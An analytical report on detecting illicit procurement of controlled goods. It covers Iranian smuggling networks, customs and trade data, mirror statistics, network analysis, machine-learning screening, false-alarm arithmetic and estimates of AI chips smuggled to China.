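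Ghasempour suspected that Modo had attracted attention and suggested a new company. His Chinese partner set up two, and a Turkish trader got another measuring system to Iran in April 2015. Meanwhile, a Portuguese company was buying precision machines for the same customer, which had paid for a warehouse in Portugal to make the purchases look genuine. Engineers from one manufacturer came there to train the Portuguese operator. An end-use inspection would have found the machine in the warehouse and no sign that its owner planned to take it apart and ship it to Iran.

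Even after the investigators knew of the network, they did not see everything it was buying. In December 2015 they asked an American manufacturer about an ultra-precision lathe it was selling to the Portuguese company, and in February 2016 they seized the lathe at a New York airport. That same month, 99 thermal cameras left Portugal for China and went on to Iran.

The table compares these cases with a longer-running one, in which Baoxia Liu and three associates allegedly bought from 15 American companies over 13 years. Victoria Cheng (2024) describes that case in *Case Study on smuggling sensitive U.S.-origin items through Chinese front companies*.

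| Case | Goods and quantities | Known dealings | Route | Earliest known clue | First purchase to first charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKS transducers | 1,185 pressure transducers | 2009–2011 | United States, China, Iran | Not stated | 4 years 7 months |
| Carbon fibre | Unknown amount in 2008; 1.5 kg in 2009; several tonnes sought in 2013 | 2008–2013 | United States, Europe, Dubai, Iran | British seizure in 2009 | About 4 years |
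| Karl Lee | Missile parts, graphite and metals; total unknown | 2006 to at least 2014 | China, Iran | Not stated; charges concerned New York banks | About 3 years |
| Sinotech Dalian | Graphite; quantity unknown | 2019–2022 | China, Iran | Not stated; charges cite two bank transfers | About 4 years, to the unsealing |
| Ardakani and Lam | Chips in batches of ten or fewer, on four occasions | 2014–2015 | United States, Canada or France, Hong Kong, Iran | Not stated | 6 years; public after 9 |
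| Ghasempour | 2 measuring systems, 1 lathe, 1 test table, 110 cameras and other machines | 2013–2016 | United States and Europe, then Portugal, Turkey or China, Iran | Dutch interception in 2014 | 2 years 7 months |
| Liu | Electronics, fasteners and a fibre-winding machine; quantities unknown | 2007–2020 | United States, China, Iran | Not stated | 16 years 4 months |

### Clues that recur

Suppliers' suspicions have exposed some purchases before delivery. *Illicit Trade*, the Institute for Science and International Security's index of its case studies up to 2018, lists a case in which a company detected large Iranian valve orders by looking at the items and the buyers instead of relying on control lists. In another case, a company and the authorities worked together to disrupt an Iranian purchase. Suppliers can also help after investigators approach them. The lathe manufacturer, for example,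 revealed how much the Portuguese company had paid.

The same index lists two American sting operations, one against a seller of aircraft parts and one against a buyer of military equipment. In a sting, an undercover agent poses as a supplier or middleman and lets the suspect explain what he wants. This produces good evidence of intent, which invoices rarely contain, but it works only if the suspect deals with the agent.

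Bank records have often been important to the charges, because dollar payments tend to pass through American banks. The two transfers in Qiao's indictment were only several thousand dollars each, but they revealed a Chinese company that outsiders had not connected to Lee's network before. *How Freight Forwarders and Front Companies Help Iran Obtain American Technology* (Bodetti 2019) reports that an aircraft-parts dealer in New Jersey received more than $5 million from Turkish accounts over four years. But Ardakani paid Lam in Chinese currency through middlemen in Dubai or Turkey, and told him that sanctions had made ordinary bank payments impossible.

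Recovered weapons provide evidence only after the goods have reached Iran and gone into a weapon. Investigators can identify a part's manufacturer from the wreckage and ask who bought the part. The American government has linked parts in wrecked Shahed drones, including some in Ukraine, to Ardakani's network. The wrecks in Ukraine cannot have led to his indictment in September 2020, because Russia began using Shaheds there two years later.

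Wreckage did help investigators after a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024. The FBI traced the drone's navigation system to the company of Mohammad Abedini, an Iranian engineer. Prosecutors charged him that December along with Mahdi Sadeghi, a Massachusetts resident. A jury convicted Sadeghi in 2026, while Abedini remained a fugitive, according to Iran Watch's *Massachusetts Man Convicted of Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran*.

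Company registers might have exposed Liu's network sooner. Two of its front companies had the same Iranian director, who also chaired an Iranian drone-parts company that had been under American sanctions since 2017. Trade databases would have been less useful. Victoria Cheng searched them for several spellings of the front companies' names and found nothing, perhaps because the databases did not cover all the years or the companies had changed their names.

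### Why these cases cannot give a detection rate

Court cases cover only the networks that prosecutors found, and nobody knows how many escaped notice. For example, if 50 networks had ended in court, the detection rate would be 83% out of a total of 60, but 1% out of 5,000. The court files would look the same either way, so estimating the detection rate requires other evidence about the undetected trade.

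The mix of clues is unrepresentative too. A buyer who emails an undercover agent is likely to face charges, and a buyer of American goods breaks American law. But someone who buys a Chinese product in China with Chinese money may never give American prosecutors grounds for a case, so American goods are probably more common in court files than in Iran's purchases. Prosecutors may also leave out a first clue that came from an informant or an intercepted message, so the earliest clue in most rows of the table could have been secret intelligence.

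The delays also don't measure how long detection took. The Dutch intercepted Ghasempour's first measuring system about nine months after the Isfahan company asked for it, but the first charges came 22 months later. Ardakani's indictment stayed sealed for more than three years. Prosecutors often keep an indictment sealed when they hope the suspect will travel to a country that will arrest him. Some investigations may have started long before the charges, and other networks may have bought what they needed and closed before anyone noticed.

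### Why the networks come back

A front company needs little more than a registration, a bank account and someone to answer emails, so its owner can replace it within weeks. The people who know the suppliers and customers are harder to replace, but many of them live in Iran or China, out of reach of American courts. Hashemi went to prison, but the FBI alleged that he tried to keep running HB Composites from there through coded messages to his brother.

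Middlemen can also make a good profit. The Isfahan company paid about $788,000 for the lathe that cost the Portuguese front company $411,300, and Reza Rejali, an employee of the Isfahan company, was secretly taking part of the difference. Sanctions increase the risk for middlemen, which probably raises the price, but a government that badly wants the goods may pay it.

The trade in rocket-fuel ingredients shows how quickly a network can adapt to sanctions. The US Treasury sanctioned the businessman Vahid Qayumi in November 2025. Two weeks later, according to the data firm Kharon, he transferred one of his Turkish trading companies to someone with the same surname. In February 2026, a company he chaired received another delivery of cotton fibre, a raw material for propellant. Kharon found nearly a dozen more companies in the network that the Treasury had not named and that still seemed to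 be operating.

Sanctions lists still help investigators, because people, factories and customers last longer than company names. Qayumi's surname appeared in the Turkish filings, and Sinotech Dalian had a factory site of 80,000 square metres that it could not easily abandon. A new front company's name won't be on the list, so a seller has a better chance of catching it by also looking up its directors, address and former owners.

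### The nuclear deal's procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran a legal way to buy sensitive goods. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a government whose companies wanted to sell Iran anything on the international nuclear control lists had to submit a proposal identifying the goods, the end user and the intended use. A working group of the deal's parties (Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union) reviewed the proposal and normally had 20 working days to recommend approval or refusal. The exporting government could later check how Iran was using dual-use goods, and the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used equipment made specially for nuclear work.

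The channel was meant to make hidden purchases easier to recognise. Before the deal, an investigator who found a suspicious lathe on its way to Iran had to work out what it was for. Once the channel opened in January 2016, buying a listed item without approval was a violation, whatever the item was for. Inspectors could also compare the approved imports with the equipment they found in Iran.

Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first years. The low number could mean that Iran wanted few such goods or that it was buying them elsewhere. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, so a company with an approved sale still risked losing its American business. The channel closed when United Nations sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Disrupts Iran’s Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* (2025)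 attributes their return to Iran's failure to meet its commitments, while Russia and China dispute that the sanctions are legally in force. Missile goods had a separate approval procedure, which expired in October 2023.

### Rocket fuel and the 2026 war

By then Iran was buying ingredients for missile fuel from China by the tonne. Solid-fuel missiles commonly use ammonium perchlorate, which is on the international missile-control list. Manufacturers can make it by converting sodium chlorate into sodium perchlorate, then converting that into ammonium perchlorate. A country that does the last steps at home has higher closure and can buy less specialized chemicals, but it needs them in bulk.

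In April 2025 the Treasury sanctioned five Chinese companies for helping Iran buy sodium perchlorate, according to The Algemeiner's *US Targets China, Iran-Based Firms in Fresh Iran Sanctions* (2025). That November it named Qayumi and his two partners, and said their network had moved hundreds of tonnes of propellant ingredients from China since 2023. The network therefore traded for about two years before the Treasury exposed it, though officials may have known about it earlier. Its companies mostly appeared to deal in food and farm products.

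The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Washington imposed further sanctions as Iran tried to replace the missiles and drones it was using. In April, the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* named a Turkish textile company that had completed hundreds of shipments of cotton linters, the short fibres left on cotton seeds, to an Iranian buyer of propellant ingredients. It also described the purchase of thousands of small motors of a kind found in downed Shahed drones. Annahar's *US imposes sanctions on companies it accuses of aiding Iran's weapons sector* (2026) reported sanctions on ten more targets in May. On 29 September, Washington sanctioned another 13, including a Beijing-based representative of Iran's defence ministry (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*).

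Officials describe some of these networks in enough detail to suggest that they had seen commercial records. In August the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* identified more than 20 people and companies that had helped an Iranian military university and other customers buy laser optics and similar equipment. It named the woman who handled billing and deliveries for a Hong Kong front company, and four other Hong Kong companies that had each sent tens of thousands of dollars to the network. The Treasury did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot tell whether an invoice or a payment first revealed the network, or whether officials looked for those records after learning of it from a spy or an intercepted message.

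Journalists found a more direct source in Iran's customs records. According to The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*, the Wall Street Journal used them to count about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use components from China to Iran's defence ministry between January and the end of June 2026. More than a dozen shipments, carrying over $6 million worth of parts, arrived two days after a temporary ceasefire on 17 June. Some entries described the goods as defence imports exempt from Iranian tariffs. An importer claiming a military exemption has to tell Iranian customs who the customer is, even if the foreign supplier never finds out.

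Flight-tracking data had given an earlier sign of the trade. Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under American sanctions, flew from China to Tehran four times a week at the beginning of March and about 27 times a week by late April. Anyone following the flights could see the increase within weeks, but the Journal did not report what was on board until late September.

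## What can customs records and trade statistics show?

Outsiders rarely get customs records as detailed as the Iranian ones the Wall Street Journal used. Most governments publish only totals, so researchers who want records of individual shipments have to buy them or find a government that puts them online.

### Totals, shipments and tenders

A customs declaration normally gives an HS code, a description of the goods, their quantity and value, the date, and the names of the buyer and seller. *Understanding nuclear trade*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre paper by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, distinguishes two forms in which governments release this information. Transactional data reproduce much of each declaration. Statistical data give totals by HS code, partner country and month or year, and leave out the names.

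The United Nations' Comtrade database is the largest collection of trade totals. About 150 countries were reporting to it when Versino and colleagues wrote, and its archives go back to 1995 or earlier. These totals cost little to obtain and cover almost everything that traders declare, so they are useful for broad questions. In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) used Comtrade to confirm that direct EU exports of embargoed goods to Russia immediately fell sharply.

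Private companies sell shipment-level data, much of it from bills of lading, carriers' receipts that name a cargo's sender and receiver. *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* (Godsey and Lincy, 2017) compared four of these services. The cheapest cost about $100 a month for ten searches a day, while six months of American data in bulk could cost $25,000. American records appeared within days, but most foreign records in one large service were about two months old. Coverage was best in the Americas. None of the four offered shipment-level records from Malaysia, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, all of which Khan's network had used.

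A few governments have published such records themselves. Pakistan put the manifests of arriving ships online, with the names of senders and receivers. Indian defence and nuclear agencies publish tenders, or invitations to bid for a contract. A tender can name the laboratory or power station that wants the goods. Tenders also cover purchases from domestic suppliers, which customs records leave out.

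### Governments that stop publishing

In 2004 India allowed its customs authorities to publish import and export data, but it ended the practice in November 2016, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Since 2022, under Section 135AA of the Customs Act, 1962, anyone who publishes the value, classification or quantity of a shipment in a way that identifies the trader, without legal authority or the trader's permission, can go to prison for up to six months.

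Russia's records have become less useful too. Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin (2026), who use Russian customs data to measure sanctions evasion, report that data are missing from May 2024 onwards. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider did examine customs data for 2025, but found no shipments in 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier data had covered (*Covering their trail*). The importers were still in business, so the customs service had probably stopped entering these shipments in the data. The missing categories suggest which goods the government considers sensitive, but investigators can no longer see who supplies them.

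Company registers can lose information in the same way. OpenSanctions (2025), which maintains a database of sanctioned people and companies, found that much of the ownership information on sanctioned companies had disappeared from Russia's register. This makes it harder to link a new front company to an old one.

Trading partners' figures can fill part of the gap. The Brussels think tank Bruegel compiles its *Russian foreign trade tracker* from data reported by 38 partner countries. But partners report only totals, and the combined figure can't be more recent than the data from the slowest country to report.

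### One code, many goods

The Harmonized System sorts all goods that cross a border into about 5,000 groups, each with a six-digit code that becomes more specific from left to right. Chapter 90 covers optical, measuring and medical instruments, heading 9026 covers instruments for measuring liquids and gases, and 9026.20 covers those that measure pressure.

The pressure transducers that Sihai Cheng sent to Iran would most likely fall under HS code 9026.20, as would an ordinary pressure gauge for a boiler. Export-control lists define the sensitive transducers by technical specifications that the HS code doesn't include. The European Union subdivides 9026.20 into ten-digit codes that separate electronic instruments from mechanical ones, but three of these codes could still apply to a controlled transducer, and all three also cover harmless goods.

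The two systems don't match because they have different purposes. Customs officials designed the HS to collect tariffs, and the precision of a gauge hardly matters for that. Nelson, in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods*, points out that a few items match exactly. Depleted uranium, for example, has its own code, 284430. But most controlled goods may fall under several codes, and each of those codes may cover several controlled goods along with many uncontrolled ones. Controlled goods are also a small part of trade. In 2018, 2.7% of American exports by value went out under a government licence.

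The trader chooses the product code, usually with little checking, and may get it wrong by accident or on purpose. Javorcik (2023) gives the example of an industrial X-ray machine covered by sanctions on Russia being declared as a dental X-ray machine, which was not covered.

Analysts use correspondence tables to find the codes under which a controlled item is probably shipped. The Joint Research Centre built a software tool for this called The Big Table, which the IAEA's trade analysts use. Specialists match pairs of documents by hand, such as the EU's control list and the HS, and the software combines the matches. If item 3.A.7 on an international nuclear list is the same transducer as item 2B230 on the EU list, and 2B230 corresponds to HS code 9026.20, then so does 3.A.7. When a list changes, specialists only have to match the new version with the old one, which saves a great deal of work.

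A correspondence table identifies the codes worth searching, but it cannot separate the goods within a code. The *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020*, by the Joint Research Centre and the American government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), tries to measure this problem for 17 commodities. It estimates the probability that trade under a code is in the controlled item, and then the probability that the item is for nuclear use. If these were, hypothetically, 20% and 10%, only 2% of the trade under the code would be for nuclear use. The Atlas uses the codes that score highest.

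### How the IAEA checks a declaration

The IAEA has to decide whether a country's account of its nuclear activities is complete, and it can compare that account with trade figures. Countries with a safeguards agreement declare their nuclear material. Those that have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, declare the manufacture and export of certain specialised equipment too.

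Mead describes how an analyst compares a country's declarations with information from the IAEA's own aid projects, industry websites, national statistics and Comtrade. The analyst checks whether the sources agree about the quantities and types of goods, the dates and places of the transfers, the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients, and the facilities involved. If they disagree, the IAEA can question the government and, within the limits of the agreement, send inspectors.

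Suppose a country declares no work on uranium enrichment, but several trading partners report selling it expensive pressure gauges. The gauges might be for a semiconductor plant. An analyst would look for such a plant and check whether the country was also importing vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium. Without the trade figures, the agency would have no reason to ask about the purchases.

The agency set up a special unit for this work in November 2004, after the discovery of Libya's programme. Tarvainen, who led the unit, explains that it also keeps a long-term record of known procurement networks. The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) coordinate their nuclear export rules and notify one another when they refuse a sale, but in 2009 the unit still had no regular access to these notices. A government may also know very little about what passes through its free-trade zones,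 in which case its declaration would be incomplete even if it were honest.

### Mirror statistics

Every international sale should appear twice in trade statistics, once as an export and once as an import. Mirror statistics compare the two records. Suppose country A reports exporting $100 million of machine tools to country B. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not, so if these add 6%, B should report imports of $106 million. If B reports only $70 million, the gap is $36 million.

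Much of this difference may be innocent. Perhaps $9 million of the machines left A in December and arrived in January, and B's customs officers classified another $15 million as machine parts. That leaves $12 million, some of which might be due to errors, exchange rates, goods waiting in a free-trade zone, or a government that suppresses a figure because it would reveal one company's business. B might also record machines that arrived through a port in C as imports from C. Some machines may also have been diverted, for example on a truck that officially left A for B but unloaded somewhere else.

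Comparing two countries' records of the same trade works best when the gap between them is large and appears suddenly. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, found such gaps in goods that left Europe for Russia's neighbours through Russia but never appeared in those neighbours' import figures. Investigators with access to both countries' records of individual shipments can look for the ones that caused a gap. The American government arranged to exchange such records with partners including Mexico, Panama and Brazil through its Trade Transparency Units, set up in 2004. Laxer (2021), who wrote the units' software, credits them in *Analysis of trade data pays off* with helping to recover billions of dollars, mainly from fraud and money laundering.

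But front companies can defeat the comparison without falsifying any figures. The MKS transducers left the United States for China and arrived there, so American exports and Chinese imports could have matched perfectly. A gap could have appeared only on the next leg, between China's exports and Iran's imports, and only if one of those countries recorded the goods and the other did not. The method is even less useful when the hidden factory is in the country that openly imports the machines, because the buyer lies only about their purpose and the two sets of figures agree.

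Vague paperwork is another obstacle. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) describes traders who give no real destination for a cargo, which leaves analysts with no import record to compare with the export record. According to Jung (2026), in *Watching Trade from Space*, none of Russia's trading partners record which Russian port handled the goods, and China, Japan and South Korea also do not report whether the goods went by sea, rail or road.

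Jung therefore uses satellite radar as a second record of activity in ports. The method compares successive radar images of a port and adds up the changes, most of which come from moving ships, containers and vehicles. A model trained on American ports ranked 113 European ports by their trade fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58 between the predicted and actual rankings. At Russia's western ports, estimates from ships' radio transponders fell by about half after February 2022, but the radar measure hardly changed. Ships turning off their transponders would explain the difference. The radar measure can distinguish ports whose trade differs tenfold but not ports whose trade differs by half, so it is too coarse to find a few containers.

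### Unusual prices

Dividing a shipment's value by its quantity gives the unit price, which can distinguish goods that share a customs code. Controlled pressure transducers cost around $1,000 each, far more than ordinary gauges and far less than the most sophisticated instruments. Versino and colleagues filtered two years of world exports to one unnamed country under customs code 9026.20, keeping only the months in which the average price was between $800 and $1,200. This removed most of the trade and left a small set of sales that an analyst could ask about.

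The filter works on individual shipments and on small monthly totals, but a large total can hide the sensitive goods. If a country imports ten controlled transducers at $1,000 each and 990 ordinary gauges at $20 each in a month, the average price is just under $30 and the month's imports look harmless. The buyer of the transducers would not have to arrange this, because other buyers' ordinary purchases are enough to lower the average.

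Analysts have uncovered some frauds by checking declared prices. Laxer describes how American customs analysts noticed liquorice from Taiwan with a declared value more than a hundred times what it should have been. They traced the imports to one Californian health-products company, which led to a case worth $100 million. Unit prices also helped analysts discover that traders were smuggling gold out of Guyana. In both cases the false price was part of the scheme. A front company buying a lathe has no such reason to declare an absurd price, and if it pays and declares the normal price, a check of unit prices will not detect it.

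Resale may be easier to notice. The Isfahan company in the previous section paid almost twice what its Portuguese front company had paid for the same lathe, so a customs officer who saw both invoices would have had good reason to ask about the difference. But a high price can also reflect the ordinary cost of trading under sanctions. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) reports that unit values of goods going to Russia rose substantially after 2022.

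Software can run such checks on a large scale. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, applied several tests to 100,000 trade records. One test flagged prices far outside the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of prices. Others looked for exceptionally large trades and vague descriptions. The tests found 1,351 unusual prices and gave 1,288 shipments a high priority for inspection. Neither figure is a count of illegal trades, because customs officers would still have to investigate the shipments.

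### From known buyers to unknown ones

Front companies change their names more easily than their suppliers. In network analysis, analysts therefore start with buyers already under suspicion, identify their suppliers, and then look at those suppliers' other customers.

The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a non-profit research group, used this method on Pakistan's nuclear programme. Margolin (2020), in *Trick of the Trade*, explains the steps:

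1. Analysts found 55 Pakistani companies in the trade data that the American or Japanese government had listed for nuclear procurement.
2. They searched more than 4 million shipment records and found 955 foreign companies that had supplied at least one of the 55.
3. They added the other Pakistani customers of those suppliers. The network now had 3,080 companies and other organisations, connected by 35,872 shipments.
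4. They picked out the 33 foreign suppliers that had sold to two or more of the listed companies.
5. They examined the Pakistani customers of those 33, including the goods they bought, their addresses and their corporate connections, and judged 46 unlisted companies to be high-risk.

The fourth step matters most, because any large electronics dealer might have one bad customer by chance, but a dealer with several is more likely to belong to the network. One of the 33 was Sunton Tech, a Hong Kong company that no government had listed. In 2016 and 2017 it sent at least 60 shipments to an alias of a Pakistani missile organisation. It also supplied at least six other companies on the American list and two of the 46 high-risk companies.

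If the 3,080 includes the 955 suppliers and the 55 listed companies, roughly 2,000 other Pakistani buyers remain, of which the analysts considered about 2% high-risk. In a later publication, C4ADS calls all 3,080 "new entities of concern in Pakistan", which is wrong because many were foreign and most had done nothing suspicious beyond sharing a supplier.

C4ADS needed a different starting point for India because few Indian buyers were on any government's list. It collected more than 40,000 tenders and found 222 companies with contracts at seven nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. Of these, 86 had worked for at least two. C4ADS then looked up what those companies had bought abroad between January 2017 and July 2019, and found 124,089 imports, 92% of them from NSG countries. Many of these goods must have been for other customers, and Margolin stresses that the contracts were not necessarily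 illicit. Foreign suppliers can use the finding to identify Indian customers that might pass goods to an unsafeguarded facility.

In both countries the researchers knew that the programme existed. Margolin expects that an unknown programme would be much harder to find. The method needs either a list of suspects or a facility that advertises its contracts, and a new covert programme might provide neither. Smuggled goods that are never declared do not appear in the records. Export licences are private, so the researchers could seldom tell whether a suspicious purchase was illegal.

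### Machine learning

In supervised learning, a computer uses many examples with known answers to find which features go with which answer. Nelson, a former IAEA trade analyst, proposes doing this separately for each controlled good. For maraging steel, for instance, customs officials would take past exports that carried its control-list number and find the HS codes that exporters had used. They would then collect ordinary shipments under the same codes and compare the two groups by value, weight, quantity and destination.

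Ordinary shipments would greatly outnumber controlled ones, so a program could score well by calling everything ordinary. Nelson would correct for this by creating artificial examples with values between those of real controlled shipments. The program would then build a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether a shipment is controlled. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the price per kilogram is above some level. Officials would set aside some of the records to test the result.

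Nelson describes this as a theoretical exercise, and the percentages in the paper's worked example are invented. The forest's examples of controlled goods would all come from exporters who had declared them properly. The records of a smuggler who gives a false weight or destination might look nothing like these examples, so the forest would probably be better at finding careless exporters than dishonest ones. A test on past records might not reveal this weakness.

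*Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports on a two-year pilot in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and C4ADS tried machine learning on real records. Searching for product codes from the control lists was of little use for finding new suspects because the codes were too broad. Two other methods did better.

One model was a random forest that recognised known companies under unfamiliar spellings of their names. It also looked at addresses, goods and trading partners, so it could connect "Big Tech Electric" with "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd.", in the pilot's made-up example. It found about 12,000 shipments that the ordinary search had missed and doubled the number of shipments linked to known companies, but it was poor at finding new companies.

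The other method was an autoencoder, a program that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained it on trade records that excluded companies linked to the weapons programme. It learned to reconstruct ordinary shipments well, so a large error meant that a shipment was unusual. It produced 50 new leads from 4.3 million records. One was a company about 30 minutes from an enrichment facility. The company had imported lathes, ball bearings, heat exchangers and valves, but there was no trace of it online or in company registers. The network method had missed it because the company had no recorded trade with any known suspect. During the project, the American government acted against two of the company's foreign suppliers.

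Newer research has mostly addressed other questions. Lee, Lim and Yim (2026), in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, used trade data to predict which countries pose a proliferation risk. The most informative HS code was 360300, which the study describes as explosives for signalling, ahead of the code for nuclear reactors and their parts. A code can be a good predictor without having much to do with building a bomb, so this result may help to rank countries but gives an inspector little idea which shipment to open. The IAEA held a workshop on AI for nuclear verification in January 2025, partly to help it write its own policies for using AI.

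### How many leads were confirmed?

| Work | Records searched | What it flagged | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margolin, Pakistan | More than 4 million | 46 companies | The United States listed at least six companies that the research had identified, though perhaps not from these 46 |
| Arterburn and colleagues, autoencoder | 4.3 million | 50 leads | The United States listed at least four of the companies |
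| Arterburn and colleagues, name matching | 6,179 in one week | 46 shipments | Analysts rejected two after about an hour's review |
| Bin Ramli | 100,000 | 1,288 priority shipments | Left for customs officers to review |
| Nelson | None | None | A proposal only |

The listings here are additions to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. If each lead was one company, four out of 50 is 8%. The six from the Pakistan study are harder to express as a percentage, because the 46 were by definition companies that no government had listed, and the six joined the list during the research.

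A listing means that American officials shared the researchers' suspicion. It is weaker evidence than a conviction or an inspection, and officials may have looked at the same trade records. However, an unlisted company may still be guilty. The share of good leads could therefore be higher or lower than 8%. The figure also cannot give a detection rate, for the same reason that the Iranian court cases cannot.

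Some earlier searches had clearer results. Godsey and Lincy recall that in 2009 the Wisconsin Project found a Chinese missile exporter still selling to the United States, despite an import ban, through a company that nobody had connected with it. The Treasury then added the new name to its sanctions list. In 2016, C4ADS and a South Korean institute used shipment records to examine the companies of Ma Xiaohong, a Chinese businesswoman whose trade with North Korea exceeded $500 million. The United States sanctioned and indicted Ma that September, a month after their report. In both cases the researchers began with a particular company or country in mind.

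### Rare shipments and false alarms

False alarms far outnumbered real detections in the opening section's machine-tool example, and the problem gets worse as illicit shipments become rarer. Suppose 40 of 4 million shipments are illicit, and a program catches 99% of the illicit shipments and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Illicit | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 40 | 3,999,960 |
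| Flagged | About 40 | About 4,000 |
| Not flagged | Fewer than 1 | About 3,996,000 |

Inspectors would have about 4,040 flagged shipments, each with a 1% chance of being illicit. No program in this section has shown such accuracy at finding unknown buyers.

This explains why only two of the 46 flags in the pilot's name-matching test were mistakes. The targets were companies that were already known, and they accounted for about one shipment in 140 that week. If the targets were as rare as the illicit shipments in the illustration, one in 100,000, a much larger share of the program's flags would be wrong.

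A 1% chance may still justify a first look at 4,040 shipments, though opening that many containers would be harder to justify. The analysts in the pilot took about an hour to look through 46 shipments. At that speed, one person would need 88 hours for the first look, or a little over two working weeks.

A second clue can shorten the list considerably. Suppose that 90% of illicit shipments, but only 1% of honest ones, go to an address that a sanctioned company has also used. If inspectors keep only the flagged shipments that went to such an address, about 36 illicit shipments and 40 honest ones remain, and the chance that a flagged shipment is illicit rises from 1% to 47%. A third clue of the same quality would raise it to almost 99%, leaving about 32 illicit shipments and probably no honest ones. But each clue also excludes some illicit shipments, so inspectors would by then have missed 8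 of the original 40.

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that an honest shipment flagged by the program is no more likely than any other honest shipment to share a sanctioned company's address. It might be more likely if, for example, the program flags small traders in Hong Kong, because small traders often share the address of the agent who registered them. If 20% of the falsely flagged shipments had such an address, 800 honest shipments would remain instead of 40, and the chance that a flag was right would be only 4%.

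Two entries on the same customs declaration do little to corroborate each other, because whoever misdescribed the goods may also have invented the customer. A record kept by someone else is usually better. For example, a manufacturer may have a record of refusing to sell the same model to a company with the same telephone number, and the buyer cannot alter that record by changing the customs form.

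## How much gets past sanctions enforcement?

Court cases and lists of suspicious shipments cannot show how much trade escapes notice. Researchers can better estimate this for AI chips smuggled to China, because evidence exists at both ends of the trade. Prosecutors and journalists have traced chips leaving legitimate suppliers, and journalists have also interviewed dealers who sell them in China, where selling them is legal. Researchers can estimate the total from each end and compare the results.

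The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the think tank IFP, estimated China's own output of such chips at 1–4% of American production in 2025, so Chinese companies had good reason to look for smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity on the same date at 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's total sales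 at more than 13 million.

### Two counts of the same chips

The first count uses allegations of chip diversion that Epoch AI collected from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up almost 90% of this. The other ten cases range from six chips handled by a college student to about 10,000.

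Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may have gone somewhere other than China. The model therefore uses ranges for what reached China, with $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers and zero to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. It also reduces the total by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reporting. Dividing the result by the detection rate gives an estimate that includes undiscovered smuggling.

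The second count starts with the number of dealers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. The model assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Some companies probably arrange their own imports, so the model assumes dealers handle about 82% of the trade. This raises the example's total to about 146,000.

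Few facts support the range for each dealer's sales. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The largest dealer in a Financial Times investigation reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth in a few months of 2025. The total depends greatly on whether there were two such dealers or ten, and a reporter who calls shops may not find out how many there were.

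Epoch AI combined this evidence in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result. The diversion count has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale count has a median of about 700,000 and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The simulation then averages the two, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities.

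The combined interval may be too narrow because it treats the errors in the two counts as unrelated. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either count, since an average of two independent values is very low only if both are low. But the two counts share five cases, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China may be the ones that prosecutors say left Supermicro. This overlap also makes the fairly close agreement between the two medians weaker confirmation than it would be if the evidence were separate.

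### Where the 25% comes from

The detection rate has the largest effect on the diversion count. Epoch AI based its median of about 25% partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), not on chip smuggling itself. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling. It also argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

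This guess is reasonable but hard to test. Nobody has audited a random sample of AI chip buyers, as a tax office can do with taxpayers to find out how much evasion its ordinary checks miss.

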